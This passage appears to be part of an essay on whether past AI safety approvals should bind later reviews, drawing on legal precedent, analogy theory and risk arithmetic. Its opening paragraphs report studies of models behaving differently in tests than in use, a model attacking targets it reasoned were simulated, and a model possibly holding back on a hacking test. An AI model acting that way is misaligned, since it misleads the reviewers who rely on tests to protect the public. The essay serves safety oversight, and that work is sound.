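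Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. This is compatible with peralice's result, because the added line also described what the benchmark measured.

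So h3 as defined in the example doesn't always favor the same side. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, its good results are misleading and h3 should count against approval. If it behaves worse in tests, the results exaggerate the danger. The reviewers should replace h3 with a dimension that records the size and direction of the gap. OpenAI has started to track this gap, according to Hsu and Arnesen. But a new model has no record of real use to compare with its tests. A company could collect one by releasing the model to vetted users first, although they may use it quite differently than the public would.

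Some models also misbehave in a test and reason that nobody in it is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this in simulated versions of the AISI incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a failure even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

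Reviewers can therefore record a hazard when a model behaves badly in a test, but a good result from a model that adapts to tests is weaker evidence that the hazard is absent. This affects other factors besides h3. Suppose a new model has a3, h1 and h3, and completed no network attacks in testing. If the reviewers record h2 as absent, the case is open and they may approve the release. But the model may have held back on the hacking test too, so h2 is unknown. If h2 is present, P2 forces a refusal under both models of precedent. Before approving the release, the reviewers need to test for h2 in a way that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

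## Whether an earlier approval should bind or only inform

In 2020 the US Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law that required doctors who perform abortions to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital. Four years earlier it had struck down a nearly identical law from Texas. Chief Justice John Roberts had dissented in the Texas case and still thought the decision was wrong, but he cast the deciding vote against the Louisiana law because of the precedent.

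It would be strange for a safety reviewer to do the same. Suppose a new model matches P1, the approved model in the invented archive, and later tests suggest that P1 was never safe. If the reviewer follows the precedent anyway, two dangerous models will be in use instead of one.

### What a decision can make true

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which a court made it, such as the quality of the judges and the evidence, are a good reason to believe it is correct. It has practical authority if it helps to make the law what it is. Common-law precedents have practical authority. If a court with the power to do so rules that people who receive trust property without paying for it must return it, that is the law, at least partly because of the court's ruling.

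A reviewer's finding that a model can't help anyone build a weapon doesn't change what the model can do, so the finding can only have theoretical authority, which it loses when better evidence contradicts it. The legal scholar Schauer separates precedent from argument by analogy on similar grounds in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*. An analogy is supposed to persuade the decision-maker, whereas a precedent constrains even a decision-maker who disagrees with it.

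Courts don't treat findings of fact as precedents. In most cases the parties agree about the law and disagree only about what happened, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia these cases create no precedent. If one court finds that a defendant bribed an employee, the next court still has to hear the evidence about a different defendant. The formal models start after somebody has already listed the facts.

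Courts have good reasons to follow decisions they disagree with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that people need to know how courts will decide so that they can plan, and that a duty to follow precedent also makes arbitrary decisions harder. Fairness is another reason, since it seems wrong to treat two people differently if their cases are alike.

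Fairness is a weak reason to repeat a mistaken safety approval. If inspectors wrongly passed one company's faulty brakes, its competitor doesn't gain a right to sell equally faulty brakes, which would endanger people who had no say in either decision. The regulator can treat the two companies alike by withdrawing the first approval. A court usually can't reopen a lawsuit that ended years ago, so it has fewer ways to treat like cases alike.

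Predictability matters more, because a developer may spend years and a lot of money on a system that resembles an approved one. But much of what a developer needs to know is how much risk the reviewers will accept, and reviewers can commit to that without promising to ignore a bad test result.

### Finding the risk and accepting it

An approval therefore combines a finding about how likely and serious the harm is with a judgment that the benefit justifies the risk. Safety engineers already separate the two. They define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the risk that remains after the engineers have reduced it. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a training method that, according to OpenAI and Apollo Research, cut the risk of scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own ends) from over 10 percent to under 1 percent.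 Whether the method works that well is a factual question, but rerunning the same test could not settle whether the remaining risk is low enough.

Suppose reviewers estimate that a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, so the expected damage is $1 million a year. They approve it because it brings benefits worth $50 million a year. After further tests, they revise the chance to 1 in 10, which raises the expected damage to $100 million a year. They can now refuse the next system of this kind because they have corrected their estimate of the risk, without changing their view of how much damage is worth accepting for $50 million in benefits.

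Multiplying probability by severity doesn't work for the worst outcomes. As Feakins and colleagues point out, the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite. If so, even a negligible chance of one makes the expected damage infinite for careful and reckless projects alike, and somebody has to judge directly which chances are worth taking. British safety regulation relies on the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a risk owner stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Deciding what counts as grossly disproportionate is also partly a value judgment.

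The formal models of precedent fit an approval's judgment of how much risk is acceptable much better than its estimate of the risk. Horty defends precedent as a sensible way for people with different values to build a shared ranking of reasons. If one reviewer would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a certain accident and another would accept only 1 in 10,000, no experiment will show which of them is right. An organization still needs one standard, and keeping the first one until someone with authority changes it is a reasonable way to get it. But if one reviewer estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another measures it at 1 in 10, the earlier figure shouldn't prevail just because it came first.

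A ranking of factors usually mixes a judgment about what matters with a prediction. When Jo ranked Emma's age above her unfinished dinner, Jo was mostly deciding what matters in that household. But the reviewers who ranked P1's safeguards above its internet access were also predicting that safeguards like these would prevent most of the harm a model could do online. If that prediction is false, the ranking is worth very little, however consistently later reviewers follow it.

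Reviewers can record the risk they estimated and the benefit they expected separately from their decision to accept that risk for that benefit. The a fortiori rule is quite safe when risk and benefit are its only dimensions. Anyone who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident for a certain benefit should also accept a smaller chance of the same accident for the same benefit. If encryption stops a filter from working, reviewers should raise their estimate of the risk, so the rule no longer forces approval.

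Even this rule needs one more dimension. If a thousand systems each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

A risk that was acceptable for the first system may not be acceptable for the thousandth, so the file should also record the total risk from systems already in use.

### When an old finding is good evidence

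A factual finding can still inform a later review without binding anyone, but how useful it is depends on why the earlier system was safe. Suppose an old model couldn't give usable instructions for making a nerve agent because its developer had removed the relevant chemistry from the training data. Testers confirmed this with the model's request filter switched off. Two new models differ from the old one only in the ways shown in the table.

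| | Old model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry removed from training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Request filter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web search | No | Yes | No |
| Gives usable instructions | No | Not tested | Not tested |

Under the a fortiori model of precedent, each new model differs from the old one in one relevant way. Model A has an extra hazard and Model B lacks a safeguard, so the old approval doesn't require reviewers to approve or reject either of them.

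The philosopher Mary Hesse, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes, would treat the two models very differently. She required a causal link between the known similarities and the feature being carried over, and no known difference in any property essential to that link. The old model failed because it lacked the chemistry knowledge, and Model B lacks it too. The filter played no part in the result, so its absence from Model B doesn't weaken the evidence. Model A can look up the chemistry, which removes the only reason to expect the same result, however much else the models have in common.

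This doesn't mean reviewers should release Model B, because the filter may be important for other dangers and the old finding is evidence only about nerve agents. In a related criticism of Hesse, the philosopher Paul Bartha argues that which differences are essential depends on the conclusion. For example, web search greatly affects whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but hardly affects whether it is polite.

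Bartha also thinks that requiring a causal link is too strict. Bartha instead requires a clear connection in the old case between the known similarities and the feature in question, such as a mathematical proof or a strong correlation. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference between the cases. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its color and its crooked path, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. Franklin knew of no cause connecting those twelve properties with attraction to metal points.

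The weaker condition suits AI developers, who often can't explain why a model refuses dangerous requests but may know that models trained in a certain way have regularly refused them. But Bartha claims only that an analogy that meets both conditions makes its conclusion worth investigating. Franklin ended the list with "Let the experiment be made." A reviewer who wants to skip testing therefore needs a stronger argument than an analogy that meets these conditions.

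In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, Davies and Russell describe an argument by analogy strong enough to be a proof. They start with two cars of the same make, model, engine, year and condition. If one is worth about $3,500, the other probably is too, but if one is red, the other could be any color. The similarities are the same in both arguments, but they determine a car's value and not its color.

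Davies and Russell call this kind of background knowledge a determination rule. Let F(x) be the relevant features of a thing x, and G(x) the property that someone wants to infer. F determines G if, for all x and y,

F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y)

With this rule, anyone who knows the value of one car can deduce the value of a matching one. They still need the first car's value, because the rule doesn't contain any prices.

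The rule also shows which similarities to ignore. In another example, a program must infer the native language of Jack, a British man who is six feet tall. Giuseppe is an Italian man of the same height, and Jill is a British woman who is two inches shorter. Giuseppe has more in common with Jack than Jill does, but the program has a rule that nationality determines native language (except for the Swiss). It therefore ignores Giuseppe and correctly infers from Jill's native language that Jack's is English.

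For the nerve-agent example, a determination rule might be that a model's training, tools and safeguards together determine whether it will give usable instructions. Neither Model A nor Model B matches the old model on all three, so this rule gives no answer for either. A narrower rule about what a model can do with its filter switched off would leave out the safeguards. Model B would then match the old model, and the reviewers could apply to Model B the finding that the old model can't give the instructions.

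A reviewer who uses the a fortiori model to infer that a system is safe assumes even more than a determination rule. Let F(x) ≤ F(y) mean that x is at least as favorable as y on every listed feature, and let G be the risk. The reviewer assumes that

F(x) ≤ F(y) ⇒ G(x) ≤ G(y)

If two systems match on every feature, each is at least as favorable as the other, so this assumption implies that their risks are equal. It therefore implies the determination rule, and adds that each feature can only push the risk in one direction. The encryption example shows that this added claim is sometimes false.

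Davies and Russell list "case description determines legal outcome" among their examples. Courts can help make this rule true by following precedent. Similarly, safety reviewers who decide consistently can make the listed features determine whether a system gets approved, but not what the system does.

Checking whether a determination rule is true can be as hard as testing the new system. Davies and Russell acknowledge that they haven't solved how to acquire such rules, but suggest inferring them from past cases as one way. A single pair of systems with the same features and different behavior would refute a rule, but a developer with thirty past releases may never have had two that matched closely enough to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same objection about testing drugs on animals. Researchers don't know every attribute that affects how a drug works, and a main purpose of the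 tests is to catch reactions that no theory predicted. Tests of AI models have much the same purpose, so replacing them with a list of known features removes the protection that reviewers need most.

### Three policies

Approvals and refusals don't have to carry the same force as precedents. Mullins distinguishes two kinds of precedent, strict and persuasive. When an earlier decision applies to a new case and there is no relevant difference, the decision-maker must follow a strict precedent, however strong the losing side's reasons seem. A persuasive precedent gives the decision-maker a reason to follow it, but they may depart from it for a sufficiently strong reason. Mullins keeps the two kinds in separate case bases, and a strict precedent always prevails over a persuasive one.

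| Policy | Strict precedents | Persuasive precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Both bind | Approvals and refusals | None |
| Neither binds | None | None; old decisions are only evidence |
| Refusals bind, approvals inform | Refusals | Approvals |

Reviews are most predictable when both approvals and refusals bind. Developers know which systems will pass, and reviewers can't invent a new objection to hold back a company they dislike or give in to pressure to approve a system just like one that was refused. But a mistaken approval then extends to every later system that is at least as strong on the listed factors, and an ordinary reviewer who notices the mistake can't stop it. The recalls of medical devices whose predecessors also had serious recalls are a warning of this risk, although they don't prove that the faults carried over.

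A defender of binding approvals can answer that even strict precedent has exceptions. The English Court of Appeal normally has to follow its own decisions, but not one that it made *per incuriam*, in ignorance of a law that would have changed the result. Mullins treats such a decision as having no authority, however strong it would otherwise have been. A safety organization could make the same exception for approvals based on an important factual mistake. That would remove most of the danger, but the approval would then bind later reviewers only to its judgment about which risks to accept, not to its factual findings.

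An earlier approval could inform a later review without binding it. Most people treat their own past decisions this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person may use an earlier decision as a shortcut but will think again if it looks doubtful. Legal theorists, including Alexander and Sherwin, discuss this approach as natural reasoning, in which a court considers earlier decisions along with everything else it knows and gives them no special force. This approach is clearly right for the factual part of a safety review, because a reviewer can rely heavily on a thorough old test and ignore a careless one, and nobody has to repeat a known mistake.

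The trouble is that developers can keep trying. Suppose each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a certain dangerous system, and these mistakes are independent. A developer who submits it to seven reviewers in turn has a

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52 percent

chance of getting at least one approval. Real reviewers would know about the earlier refusals and take them as evidence, which helps. But a reviewer who is under pressure, or who simply cares less about the hazard than the others did, would be free to set them aside. The public would also have no settled answer to how much risk is acceptable.

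**Refusals bind, approvals inform.** The obvious argument for this policy is that wrongly approving a dangerous system is usually worse than wrongly refusing a safe one. That argument is weaker than it looks. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, A the cost of a wrong approval and R the cost of a wrong refusal. Approval has the lower expected cost when pA < (1 − p)R, or

p < R / (A + R)

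If wrongly approving a system is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, reviewers should approve only when the probability p that the system is unsafe is below 1 percent. But they can apply this standard to each system without being bound by earlier approvals.

A better argument for making only refusals binding is that developers resubmit refused systems but have no reason to resubmit approved ones. Binding refusals would stop them from resubmitting a system in search of a more lenient reviewer. Reviewers would still start from earlier approvals and have to explain any departure in writing, but they could refuse a system that matches P1 if new tests went badly. The explanation should also lead someone to reopen the approval of P1. Otherwise one company could keep selling a system that its competitor is not allowed to sell.

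The EU code for AI models comes closer to the opposite policy, since it lets approvals carry over but not refusals. But its approvals don't bind as a court's precedent does, because an approval doesn't carry over if there is good evidence that the new model is riskier.

Binding refusals have drawbacks too. If reviewers wrongly refuse a medical system, patients may go without it for years, or people may use an older and more dangerous one. Early refusals may also rest on very little evidence, because reviewers tend to be careful when they don't yet understand a technology. A refusal can also outlast the facts that justified it. If companies later fix the weaknesses that made P2's network attacks possible, the refusal of P2 would still bind ordinary reviewers.

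For the most serious hazards, this policy seems better than the other two, as long as a developer with new evidence can ask a senior body to reopen a refusal. That body should have to review the evidence within a fixed time, and the developer shouldn't get to choose its members.
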